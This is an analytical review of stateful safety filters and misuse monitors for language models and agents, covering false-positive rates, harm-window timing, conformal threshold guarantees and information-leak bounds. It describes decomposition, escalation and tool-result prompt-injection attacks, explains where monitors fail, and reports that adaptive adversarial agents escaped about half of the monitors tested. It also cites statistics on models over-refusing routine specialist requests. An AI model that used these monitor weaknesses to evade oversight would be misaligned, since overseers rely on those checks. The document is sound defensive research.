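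The researchers also tested attackers who tried to disrupt the service by making TwinGate block honest users. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2% of harmless requests, however many hostile requests the attackers sent. The researchers say this is because the thresholds are so strict that honest requests are rarely close enough to the attackers' requests to be blocked.

These results deserve some caution because the live attacker came from the same framework that had produced the harmful training data, so even its adapted attacks were likely to resemble what TwinGate was trained on. Extra attempts didn't help the attacker here, whereas in the test on unlinkable identities, two attempts were always enough on unfamiliar kinds of task. However, the limits on false alarms in that test left the filters little room to block anything.

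*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) reported that grouping requests by the similarity of their embeddings made repeated jailbreak attempts much less successful than stateless filters did, but didn't stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

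## False alarms on ordinary conversations

TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, or 2,000 in a million. Sun, Li and colleagues found that it stopped 76% of the harmful plans in their test data. At that rate, if 100 harmful plans were mixed in with a million harmless requests, the filter would stop 76 of them and wrongly block about 26 harmless requests for each plan it stopped. This ratio depends heavily on how common attacks are. With ten harmful plans, the filter would wrongly block about 263 harmless requests for each plan it stopped, and with 1,000 it would wrongly block fewer than three.

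If a filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a person who sends 50 harmless requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block. The errors probably aren't independent, though. Suppose 20,000 people send 50 harmless requests each, and the filter wrongly blocks 2,000 requests in total. Independent errors would affect about 1,900 people, most of them only once. But if all the errors fell on 200 people whose work involves alarming subjects, each would lose ten of their 50 requests and could hardly use the service, even though the average error rate would still be 0.2%.

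Even an accurate filter can raise more false alarms than correct ones when attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers an extra check before a large payment, but not if it closes an account.

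Figures on wrongly closed accounts are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but only 0.4% of all bans were overturned. The share of wrong bans could be much higher, because most banned users didn't appeal.

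These calculations assume that a filter has the same false-positive rate in use as in testing. A study of "Conversational Risk Accumulation" shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik published *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* in July 2026. Their filter follows one conversation and updates three signals after each turn.

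The first signal is drift from the opening subject. An encoder embeds what the user first wanted as *e*₀ and a summary of the conversation at turn *t* as *e*ₜ. Drift is 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ), which the filter halves to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

The second is the accumulation of sensitive details. The filter picks out people, organisations and places in the model's replies and records which details the model has disclosed about each. A detail has a weight between 0.05 for public information and 0.35 for restricted information. The signal is

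Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ² / Σ *W*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the total weight of the details disclosed about person or thing *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of its listed details that this represents, and *W*ₖ is the weight of the complete list. Squaring *a*ₖ makes a nearly complete profile count far more than a few scattered facts. Suppose the list for one person has four details, with weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. The two least sensitive give a signal of 0.05, the first three give 0.28 and all four give 1.

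The third signal is growing compliance. The filter uses a list of keywords to decide whether each reply is a refusal, then fits a straight line to the last six turns. The signal rises when refusals become less frequent, and a flat trend counts as 0.5. By default, the overall score is

0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

Each signal can also rise in harmless conversations. People change topics, biographers collect details about their subjects, and a model often stops refusing once a user clears up a misunderstanding.

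Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. For each turn, it takes the three signals and five other numbers, such as the length of the reply. Unlike the weighted sum, it can learn that drift matters more when sensitive details are also accumulating. To reduce its reliance on conversation length, the researchers trained a second component to predict the length from the network's memory, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. A variant called CRA-Net DA applies the same method to the type of attack.

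### Harmless twins

The study's benchmark pairs 600 attacks with 600 harmless twins. The attacks divide a request into fragments, wear down the model's refusals or assemble private details about someone. Each twin covers the same topic as its attack and also has eight user messages, but doesn't build towards anything harmful. A detector therefore can't tell the two apart by counting messages or by recognising an alarming subject in the opening message.

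The weighted sum did little better than guessing on this benchmark, with an AUC of 0.60. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of the twins. CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.99 and flagged only 0.8%.

However, the researchers had built all the conversations from a small set of templates, so the test set reused much of the wording in the training set. They then had GPT-4o-mini write eight variants of each template and repeated the training and testing. CRA-Net's AUC fell to 0.83, and it flagged 42.5% of the twins. Its nearly perfect first result evidently depended on the repeated wording. CRA-Net DA had an AUC of 0.92 in both versions, but still flagged 17.5% of the reworded twins.

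The twins for one type of attack were also poorly matched. In the attacks that assembled private details, the targets were invented private individuals, while the twins asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The software that picks out names found more of them in the twins, so the weighted sum usually scored the harmless conversations higher than the attacks, with an AUC of 0.16. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. The mismatch also matters for better detectors, which could separate the two groups by learning whether the person is famous. A closer twin would be a conversation in which someone looks up a new manager's role and office before a first meeting.

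GPT-4o-mini separated attacks from twins perfectly when it read the full conversations. The twins are hard for a detector that reads a few numbers per turn but apparently easy for one that reads the text. In the test on unlinkable identities, even reading the text can't separate the matched requests, because nothing in their content shows who will misuse the answer. Most real cases of topical overlap probably fall between these two extremes.

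### The length confound

The study also found a serious fault in an older test set. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,400 attack questions whose meaning depends on earlier turns, to measure how often language models comply with them. Mishra and colleagues used a later collection of 1,800 conversations based on that work. All 750 conversations labelled as gradual escalation had three user messages, and the other 1,050 had one each, so a filter could separate the two groups just by counting messages.

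Counting the messages therefore gives an AUC of 1. The weighted sum reached 0.9999, largely because a one-message conversation cannot drift from its opening.

Many of the 1,050 shorter conversations were direct attacks, so they weren't a sample of harmless use either. GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of only 0.66 on this collection, which is understandable because a judge that correctly recognises harm in both groups will have trouble telling them apart. The fault doesn't invalidate the original *CoSafe* results, which measured how language models respond to attacks, but it makes the later collection nearly useless for comparing detectors.

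To remove the difference in length, the researchers compared the 750 escalation attacks with 132 ordinary conversations that also had three user messages. The weighted sum's AUC fell from 0.9999 to 0.08. The ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did, so the filter nearly always rated their conversations more dangerous than the attacks.

### Moving a threshold to ordinary chats

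Mishra and colleagues then applied their thresholds to ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used about 1,000 conversations of 2 to 16 user messages, after removing any that contained certain unsafe keywords. They describe each threshold as the one that catches 90% of attacks in the test set used to choose it.

| Detector | Test set used to choose the threshold | Threshold | False-positive rate per conversation |
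|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Older collection | 0.018 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | Original twins | 0.994 | 0% |
| Weighted sum | Reworded twins | 0.643 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Original twins | 0.994 | 11.6% or 0% |
| CRA-Net | Reworded twins | 0.643 | 20.0% |
| CRA-Net DA | Original twins | 0.667 | 0% or 60% |
| CRA-Net DA | Reworded twins | 0.697 | 0% |

Where the table gives two rates, the first is from the paper's text and the second from its results table, and it is unclear from the paper which is right. The 100% rate comes from a smaller sample, in which the filter flagged all 120 conversations.

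The paper doesn't report how many attacks the weighted sum still catches at the thresholds that gave no false alarms, but it must be very few. Those thresholds match CRA-Net's to three decimal places, so the researchers seem to have reused them for a score on a very different scale. Even with the other two signals at their maximum, the weighted sum reaches 0.994 only if the conversation's embedding points in almost the opposite direction to the embedding of its opening (a cosine similarity of about −0.97). If the two embeddings are at right angles, the highest possible score is 0.825.

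The attacks in the older collection had an average score of 0.152 and a maximum of 0.688, so a threshold of 0.994 would have caught none of them. A threshold of 0.643 could have caught at most 24%, because if more attacks had scored that high, the average would have been above 0.152. It would probably have caught far fewer. A false-positive rate of 0% is expected from a filter that flags almost nothing.

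High false alarm rates returned when Mishra and colleagues added two more types of attack to the benchmark. At thresholds set for 90% recall per conversation, CRA-Net flagged 80% of the ShareGPT conversations and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. The researchers then chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% of the ShareGPT conversations and measured recall on the benchmark. CRA-Net caught 64% of attacks, and CRA-Net DA caught 100% with no false alarms. They recommend this last setting for production.

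Starting from ordinary traffic is sensible, but the result for CRA-Net DA is hard to trust. Its threshold rose only from 0.476 to 0.492, yet its false-positive rate fell from 100% to 0% and its recall rose from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't catch more attacks in the same test set, so at least one of the recall figures must be wrong or come from a different version of the model. Even if the figures were right, a margin of 0.016 could easily disappear with a slightly different group of users.

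The researchers also used the same 1,000 conversations to choose the threshold and measure false alarms, which makes the false-positive rate look lower than it would be on new conversations. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a language model's internal activity, avoids this by choosing the threshold on one set of real users' prompts and measuring false alarms on another.

### Transfer to human conversations

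Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net on 972 conversations, after training it only on their synthetic ones. The attacks were the 750 escalation conversations from the older collection, which they describe as human-written. The other 222 were harmless ShareGPT conversations, also with three user messages each. CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.919 and CRA-Net DA had 0.929, so what the network learned from synthetic conversations carried over to attacks from a different source.

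The threshold carried over much less well. At the setting chosen on the synthetic data, CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the attacks (about 155) and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations (about four). A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks would also have flagged 16.2% of the harmless conversations. A provider with only the synthetic data could not have known this in advance.

In this test, about 97% of the alarms at the first setting were correct, but only because attacks outnumbered harmless conversations by more than three to one. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 88 would be correct.

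The test also barely measures how a detector handles harmless conversations on the same topics as attacks. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, and the keyword filter had removed many of the harmless conversations most likely to resemble an attack. A detector could therefore do well by distinguishing typical ShareGPT conversations from typical test attacks.

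### Testing for topical overlap

A fair test of whether topical overlap causes false alarms has to include harmless conversations on the same subjects as the attacks. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a detector based on surface signs of risk flagged 24.8% of harmless conversations that were only loosely matched to attacks, but 84.4% of those that shared much of the attacks' wording. Testing only on the loosely matched conversations would have greatly understated the problem. A stricter threshold lowered the overall false-positive rate to 4.9%, but recall per conversation then fell to 18.1%.

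The test should also keep repeated requests, which TwinGate's test set lacked, so that popular questions appear as often as they do in real use. People tend to reword a blocked request and try again. A filter with a memory may treat the second attempt as further evidence of a plan, so an innocent person could become more likely to be blocked with each try. Counting the people affected, as well as the requests, would show this effect.

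Legitimate specialists are the most likely to be blocked repeatedly. Anthropic's earlier safety filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam, but 26.05% from a much harder one. Larger versions of the filter generally made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection, so part of the problem was the filter's limited ability to interpret chemistry questions.

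Language models can also refuse specialists' requests even when there is no separate filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of language models and the software that runs them as agents, and found that they refused routine biology research at significant rates. These rates varied widely between providers, and the models still missed many concealed threats.

A stateful filter could raise more false alarms on specialists, because their whole history concerns the subject that looks suspicious. It could also raise fewer, if the history makes their profession clear. In the job fraud example, the specialist to include would be a careers adviser who prepares résumés for many clients. The adviser's account would be full of résumés under different names, much like the fraudster's, and a good filter would have to detect that the adviser isn't inventing the candidates or their referees.

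Such difficult cases are much rarer in real traffic than in the test, so they can't show how many false alarms a provider should expect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends estimating that number from the service's own harmless traffic and reporting the share of alarms that are correct across a range of plausible attack rates. A test therefore needs two harmless sets, one of conversations that closely resemble attacks and one sampled at random from real use.

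The random sample has to be large, with the odd conversations left in. All 121 false alarms from Corll's scoring formula came from a set of 10,000 real WildChat conversations. The causes included role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. The other two harmless sets in that test set off no alarms, but they had only 66 conversations between them, so even at the WildChat rate they would be expected to set off fewer than one.

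The threshold also needs rechecking whenever the protected model changes, at least for detectors that read the model's internals. When Sheta and colleagues applied a threshold chosen for Llama to Qwen, the gradient detector flagged between 39% and 83% of real harmless conversations, depending on how much history it read.

Thresholds can transfer well when researchers choose them on realistic conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of three Anthropic filter systems using a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. These filters cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people discuss, and the rates include refusals of any real attacks. Still, all three rates were below the 0.1% target and within a factor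 of three of it, whereas thresholds chosen on synthetic conversations had flagged anywhere from none to all of the ordinary ones.

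## Whether monitors raise the alarm at the right moment

Recall per conversation measures whether a filter flags an attack, not when. A flag after the harm has happened can only help an investigation, and a flag on the first harmless request interrupts people before there is a good reason to. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) scored monitors on both whether and when they flagged attacks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

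The tested monitors watch agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or web search. The record of one run, called a trace, contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for each harmful trace, using three points:

- *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action.
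- *O* is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal.
- *X* is the tool call that carries out the goal.

The window runs from *E* to *X*. A commitment is usually an announcement just before a tool call, so an alarm at that point can still stop the action. The monitor's first flag counts only if it falls inside the window.

Suppose the job fraudster uses an agent that can send email and sign documents. The trace might look like this:

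| Messages | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The user asks for remote job advertisements, and the agent finds some | Early |
| 5–8 | The agent writes a résumé for "Anna" and a reference from an invented manager | Early |
| 9 | The user asks the agent to apply for a job with these documents | Early |
| 10 | The agent announces that it will send the application (*E*) | Timely |
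| 11–17 | The agent sends it and answers the employer's questions as Anna, and the user asks it to accept the offer | Timely |
| 18 | The agent announces that it will sign the contract as Anna (*O*) | Timely |
| 19 | The agent submits the signed contract (*X*) | Timely |
| 20–21 | The employer's system confirms, and the agent reports success | Late |

A monitor gets full credit if its first flag comes anywhere from message 10 to message 19, and no credit if it comes earlier or later. A monitor that first flags the invented reference at message 6 gets no credit, even if it then flags the application at message 10. A monitor that first flags the user's request at message 9 is also too early. The window is ten messages long, the median for decomposition attacks in the benchmark.

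### The recorded traces

The main set has 1,165 decomposition traces, 582 harmful and 583 harmless. The users' requests came from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm, which divides each harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, generated the agent's messages and the tool results without running any tools.

A second version of the 582 harmful traces has unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Each gap between consecutive attack requests had a 50% chance of receiving one. A plan with seven requests therefore gained three on average, so 70% of the user's requests were still part of the attack. This dilution is mild compared with Brown and colleagues' tests, in which harmful requests could be one in ten or far fewer. With Gemma as the monitor, recall per trace fell by one to five percentage points, and the share of harmful traces with a timely first flag changed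 by at most five percentage points.

The researchers also made 1,644 controls in which the agent refuses. They made three copies of each of 548 harmful traces and ended each copy with a refusal at the first harmful action, at the overall goal or at a point between them. Each copy is identical to the original up to the refusal.

### One message, the whole history or the agent's action

The main monitors are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues compared four designs:

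- The one-message monitor rates the agent's action using only the current message.
- The whole-history monitor reads everything so far and rates the intention behind the tasks.
- The action monitor reads the same history but rates only the agent's latest action.
- The quotation monitor first picks out suspicious passages from the history, then rates those passages together with the user's first message.

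These results are for decomposition attacks with Gemma as the monitor. The percentages are shares of harmful traces. The researchers let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

| Monitor | AUC per trace | Recall | Timely first flag, best threshold | Timely first flag, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
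| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

Reading the history clearly helped the monitors recognise attacks, but it didn't by itself help them raise the alarm at the right moment. The whole-history monitor had the highest recall and the worst timing. Asking it about the agent's action instead of the tasks' purpose reduced recall very little and raised the share of timely flags from 16.6% to 43.3%. With another model, Qwen3.6 27B, the best result was 53.8%, using a different prompt that also asked the monitor to judge actions.

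The last two columns differ because a stricter threshold can improve timing. Suppose a monitor scores the invented reference 6 and the sending of the application 9. With a threshold of 5, the first flag is early, but with 8 it is timely. A threshold of 8 would, however, miss an attack that never scores above 7. For the third column of figures, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold with the best timing on the test traces themselves, which a provider couldn't do in advance. For the last column, they set the threshold using only 58 separate harmless traces, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%.

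That split was an unlucky one for the action monitor, which flagged 13% of the harmless test traces. But its lead over the one-message monitor also disappeared when the researchers repeated the split 500 times. On average, the share of timely flags was 36% for the quotation monitor, 33% for the one-message monitor, 26% for the action monitor and 3.5% for the whole-history monitor. A provider with labelled attacks could choose a stricter threshold and regain some timely flags. For a provider without them, the evidence that judging actions improves timing is fairly weak, at least with Gemma.

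The benchmark's 2,828 prompt-injection traces give much stronger evidence that judging actions helps a monitor generalise. In these traces, the harmful instruction is in a tool result. In the harmless ones, the agent ignores the instruction, but the text remains in the history. The whole-history monitor gave 63% of these harmless traces the maximum score, and its AUC was 0.521, little better than guessing. The action monitor had an AUC of 0.985, and the one-message monitor had 0.921. A monitor that looks for harmful content can't distinguish an agent that obeys such an instruction from one that ignores it.

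### Why most mistimed flags were early

Both monitors usually raised their first flag too early and rarely too late. With the thresholds fixed beforehand, the whole-history monitor flagged 88.8% of harmful traces too early and 1.1% too late. The action monitor flagged 74.0% too early and 0.6% too late.

The whole-history monitor's timing looks poor partly because of how it is scored. It rates every message, including the user's, so it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. In the example, that request is message 9, one message too early to get any credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, nearly the action monitor's 43.3%. The difference between the two monitors on decomposition attacks therefore came more from which messages they rated than from what they were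 asked about those messages.

Other early flags fell on preparation. The researchers examined 21 flags from three monitors, all more than one message before the window:

- Eighteen fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a forged document or looking for a target's details.
- Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late.
- One fell on an opening message with nothing harmful in it.

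The labelling rules exclude preparation because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. In the real job fraud, however, the operators wanted the agent to write résumés and references that they could send on their own, so a monitor that waited for the agent to send something would never have raised an alarm. The harm window suits agents that carry out a plan, but it is a poor measure for a chat service whose answers are all the attacker needs.

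*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of timing, the "detection lead", which is the number of turns between the first alarm and the first harmful reply. An earlier alarm always scores better on this measure, and only the false-positive rate penalizes flagging every conversation immediately. The paper's detector had an average lead of between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three collections of conversations. Zhang and colleagues instead set a limit on how late a conversation may be halted, with a guarantee on how often the filter meets it.

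*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts the window when the risk first becomes visible and ends it at the last step where intervention can still prevent the harm. Before the agent breaks a rule, StepSafe's training gives the highest reward for asking a clarifying question and half as much for stopping the agent. Under this scheme, the invented reference might be the right moment to ask who the manager is, whereas the harm window counts an alarm at that point as a mistake.

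An early alarm doesn't always mean the monitor has detected an attack, though. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that caught 86% of the coding agents that broke their instructions. Its timing was no better than chance, because harmless code before the violation set off most of the alarms.

### Alarms on refused requests

When the agent refused at the first harmful action, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces on most models, though their thresholds allowed alarms on at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces. With Gemma, the one-message monitor flagged 28.1% of the refused traces and the action monitor flagged 46.9%.

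These alarms have the same cause as the early flags. A refused trace is identical to the harmful original until the refusal, so a monitor that flags the original during its preparation must also flag the copy before the refusal. With Gemma, both monitors gave the refusal itself the lowest possible score.

The whole-history monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the refused traces on nine of the ten models that ran it, and with Gemma it gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. The refusals briefly named a concern such as fraud, and a monitor that has to rate the purpose of the tasks can easily treat that as confirmation that the purpose is fraud.

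Pramod and colleagues count all of these alarms as false positives because the agent never did anything harmful, though they acknowledge that the user's requests gave some grounds for suspicion. If the monitor is only meant to stop the agent, an alarm on a refused request only wastes a reviewer's time. But if the service keeps a history of each account, the same alarm could help identify someone who will try again in a new chat. A provider should therefore count alarms on refused requests separately from both successes and ordinary false alarms.

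A test can also overstate a monitor's usefulness if it gives full credit for flagging requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors at a false-positive rate of 1% per request. Their recall was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on harmful requests that the protected model refused as on those it answered. Karne tested single requests, so the ratios may differ for monitors with a memory.

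### Labels, false alarms and fixed attacks

The timing results depend on where the window opens, which was also decided by a language model, Claude Opus 5. It read each harmful decomposition trace and chose the first harmful commitment. The timing figures leave out the 105 of 1,164 traces in which it found none. A model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 27. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. The refusal controls still use an earlier round of labels, which differs from the final round on where the first harmful commitment occurs in 294 of 548 traces.

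Small shifts in the labels change the results a lot. When Pramod and colleagues opened the window four messages earlier, about one step of the agent's work, the share of timely flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five monitors they compared. That increase is larger than the ten-point gap between the one-message monitor and the action monitor at their best thresholds. Those two monitors stayed in the same order, but the exact percentages depend as much on the labelling rules as on the monitors.

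The traces may also be easier or harder to judge than real ones, because one Gemma model wrote every agent message and tool result in the decomposition set. It knew the harmful goal while writing, so it could have left clues that a real agent wouldn't. To check this, the researchers had it rewrite 50 harmful traces without knowing the goal. The whole-history monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewrites, so any such clues probably made little difference.

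The researchers allowed false alarm rates of up to 10%, which is very generous given how rare attacks are in real traffic. They chose this limit because few of the monitors could meet a stricter one. When the three simplest monitors were paired with each of the two kinds of attack on Gemma, five of the six pairings had no usable threshold at a 2% limit.

The attackers also couldn't adapt in the main tests. In a small additional experiment, a model reworded recorded traces to avoid an alarm, but it couldn't change what the agent did. At most 5 of 40 attacks escaped in any setting. Pramod and colleagues don't treat this as an estimate for live attackers, who could change their requests and so change what the agent does. They cite two studies in which the agent itself was the adversary and chose its own actions. In those studies, half or more of the attacks escaped the monitors.

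## Mathematical guarantees and their assumptions

Tests on recorded attacks don't show how well a filter will handle new ones, so researchers have also tried to prove general results. Their theorems set upper limits on how much an attacker can learn from a service's answers, how many attack conversations get past a filter, and how many fragments of one plan can stay undetected. All of the theorems depend on assumptions that a provider may find hard to meet, and two of the published formulas are wrong as printed.

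### Measuring what the answers reveal together

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that judging replies one at a time is the wrong test for decomposition attacks. They measure the change in the attacker's knowledge instead. Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a prohibited question a probability of *p*₀ before using the service and *p*₁ afterwards. The leak is

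*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀)

using the natural logarithm. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives 0.02 for the small rise and 1.98 for the large one, which makes sense because an attacker who is 0.9% sure of something can't do much with it.

To test this, the researchers used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. A small model acted as the attacker and could send six requests to a larger, filtered model. Splitting the questions leaked more information on average than an automated jailbreak method did, and triggered the filters less often. In one example, three harmless-looking answers raised the probability the attacker assigned to the correct option from 10% to 98.5%, a leak of 2.25.

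Multiple-choice questions suit this measure because the researchers can read the probabilities directly from the attacking model. The measure is much harder to apply to the job fraud, because a cover letter has no list of options with one correct answer and the provider would have to know what the fraudster could already write without help.

Glukhov and colleagues average the leak over the replies a service might give, then take the worst case over a chosen set of attackers and every set of *k* questions they could ask. A defence meets their guarantee if this worst case is at most ε. Nobody can check every set of questions, so they give a theorem that bounds the total leak using the leak from each answer. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on each other once the truth is fixed.

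A small example contradicts this theorem. Suppose a prohibited question has three possible answers, and the attacker gives A, the prohibited one, a probability of 10% and B and C 45% each. A filter lets the service reveal whether B is correct, or whether C is, but refuses any request that asks about both. Ruling out B raises the probability of A to 18%, and ruling out C as well raises it to 100%. Averaged over the three possible correct answers, asking about B or C alone leaks 0.06, but asking about one and then the other leaks 0.23 in total. The theorem's limit is 0.12, because the correct answer determines both replies and the extra term is therefore zero.

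The error is in the last step of the proof, which uses a property of ordinary mutual information. Ordinary mutual information measures what the attacker learns about all three answers, whereas the leak measures only what the attacker learns about A. The sum would hold if a provider limited ordinary mutual information instead, but that limit would be stricter because it would also cover what people learn about harmless answers.

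### What limiting the leak costs honest users

One defence limits each answer's average leak to ε by refusing at random. The service gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. If the worst single answer leaks *L*, setting *t* to ε/*L* keeps the average leak within the limit. On requests where the defence applies, honest users who gain nothing from the safe reply get only a fraction *t* of the service's usual value on average.

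For example, if an answer can leak up to 2 and the provider sets ε at 0.1, *t* is 5%. Someone practising for an interview would then get answers to one question in 20. An attacker has the same 5% chance on each request but can keep trying, and asking the same question 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one real answer. The theory accounts for repetition by limiting the attacker to *k* questions, but a service that can't link accounts can't enforce that limit.

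Glukhov and colleagues also derive a cost for every defence that meets the per-answer limit. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts:

- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful one;
- the information the reply gives about permissible answers to the harmful question.

The first amount is large for someone who asks for a pasta recipe, because knowing how to poison people wouldn't settle which recipe to use. It may be small for a toxicologist, who needs many of the same facts as a poisoner. The formula gives only a ceiling on what honest people learn, not how close a well-designed defence could get to that ceiling. But if the defence can't tell the two apart, the formula makes it seem unlikely that a provider could severely restrict the poisoner without affecting the toxicologist.

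### A threshold with a promised recall

Conf-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, has a more modest aim. It guarantees that the filter will halt a chosen share of attack conversations before the user sees a prohibited reply, but it doesn't limit what an attacker learns.

After each turn, Conf-Guard computes a score, and a lower score means more suspicion. If the score is at or below a threshold, the filter withholds the newest reply and ends the conversation. The theorem works with any score. The researchers used the output of existing safety classifiers, a measure of the newest turn's distance from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns, and combinations of the two.

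They set the threshold using known attacks, in a step called calibration:

1. They label the first prohibited reply in each of *n* attack conversations.
2. For each attack, they find the lowest score up to and including that reply. A threshold at or above this value would have halted the attack in time.
3. They sort these values from lowest to highest. For a target share γ, the threshold is the value in position (*n* + 1)γ, rounded up.

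With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the position is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, which rounds up to 55. The threshold therefore halts 55 of the 60 known attacks in time, or 91.7%. With 15 attacks, the position is 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, which rounds up to 15, so the threshold has to halt all 15. With eight attacks, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There are only eight values, so the filter can guarantee the target only by halting every conversation at the start.

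The proof starts by sorting a new attack together with the 60 known ones. If the new attack is equally likely to take any of the 61 positions, it has a 55/61 chance of being among the first 55, where the filter halts it in time. That is 90.2%, just above the target. With 15 known attacks, the chance is 15/16, or 93.8%. A poor score doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes the filter halt more harmless conversations.

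These percentages are averages over all the sets of attacks a provider might have collected, but a provider has only one. With 15 attacks, there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that the resulting threshold halts fewer than 90% of future attacks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew calibration sets of different sizes, the results varied less as the sets grew.

### Exchangeability and new attacks

The claim that the new attack is equally likely to take any position assumes that the 61 attacks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This condition applies to whole conversations, so an attacker can change tactics from one turn to the next without violating it.

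Zhang and colleagues suggest that a provider could hire randomly chosen red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guarantee would then cover another attack by a team chosen the same way, but not necessarily attacks by the service's real attackers, who may be more skilled, more patient or interested in different things.

A new attack method breaks exchangeability because it can appear only after calibration. If its messages look more innocent than those of older attacks, its scores will tend to fall in the last positions, where the filter misses them. Attackers who probe the filter and keep whatever works also break exchangeability, even if they use only known methods, because the threshold then affects which attacks arrive.

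To test this, the researchers calibrated the filter on ten attack strategies and evaluated it on three others, including Crescendo. The filter still met its target in most cases, but not all. All 13 strategies came from published research, so this is a fairly mild version of the problem.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Halting a conversation at the first harmless message counts as a success, although an alarm that early doesn't count under the harm window. So does an attack that the protected model refuses, even if the filter does nothing. In one test set, about 49% of attacks failed without any filter, so the filter could meet a 90% target by stopping only about 80% of the others.

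As stated, the theorem guarantees almost nothing against decomposition attacks. If every reply is permissible on its own, there is no prohibited reply to prevent, so a filter that never halts anything meets the target. A provider could instead label the reply that completes a plan as prohibited and score the history of a whole account. The same proof would then apply to accounts if those of known and future attackers were exchangeable, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

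### Attack success at 5% false refusals

A filter can meet any target for catching attacks by halting every conversation, so its usefulness also depends on how many harmless conversations it halts. Zhang and colleagues compared filters at thresholds that halted 5% of harmless conversations. Two of the six test sets combined human-written attacks with harmless WildChat conversations. In the other four, an automated attacker based on a Gemini or GPT model talked to a protected model from the same family. In half the sets, the researchers told the protected model to comply, so stopping attacks depended mainly on the filter.

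The table gives the share of attacks in which the user saw at least one prohibited reply:

| Attacks | Protected model | Llama Guard 3, current turn | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Human-written | Normal | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini | Told to comply | 47.6% | 73.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
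| Gemini | Normal | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT | Told to comply | 28.4% | 59.1% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT | Normal | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Conf-Guard had a clear lead on the human-written attacks. On the automated ones, it differed from the best existing classifier by at most four attacks out of 208, and in one set it let through one more attack than that classifier. These differences come from the choice of score, since the theorem's guarantee is the same however good the score is.

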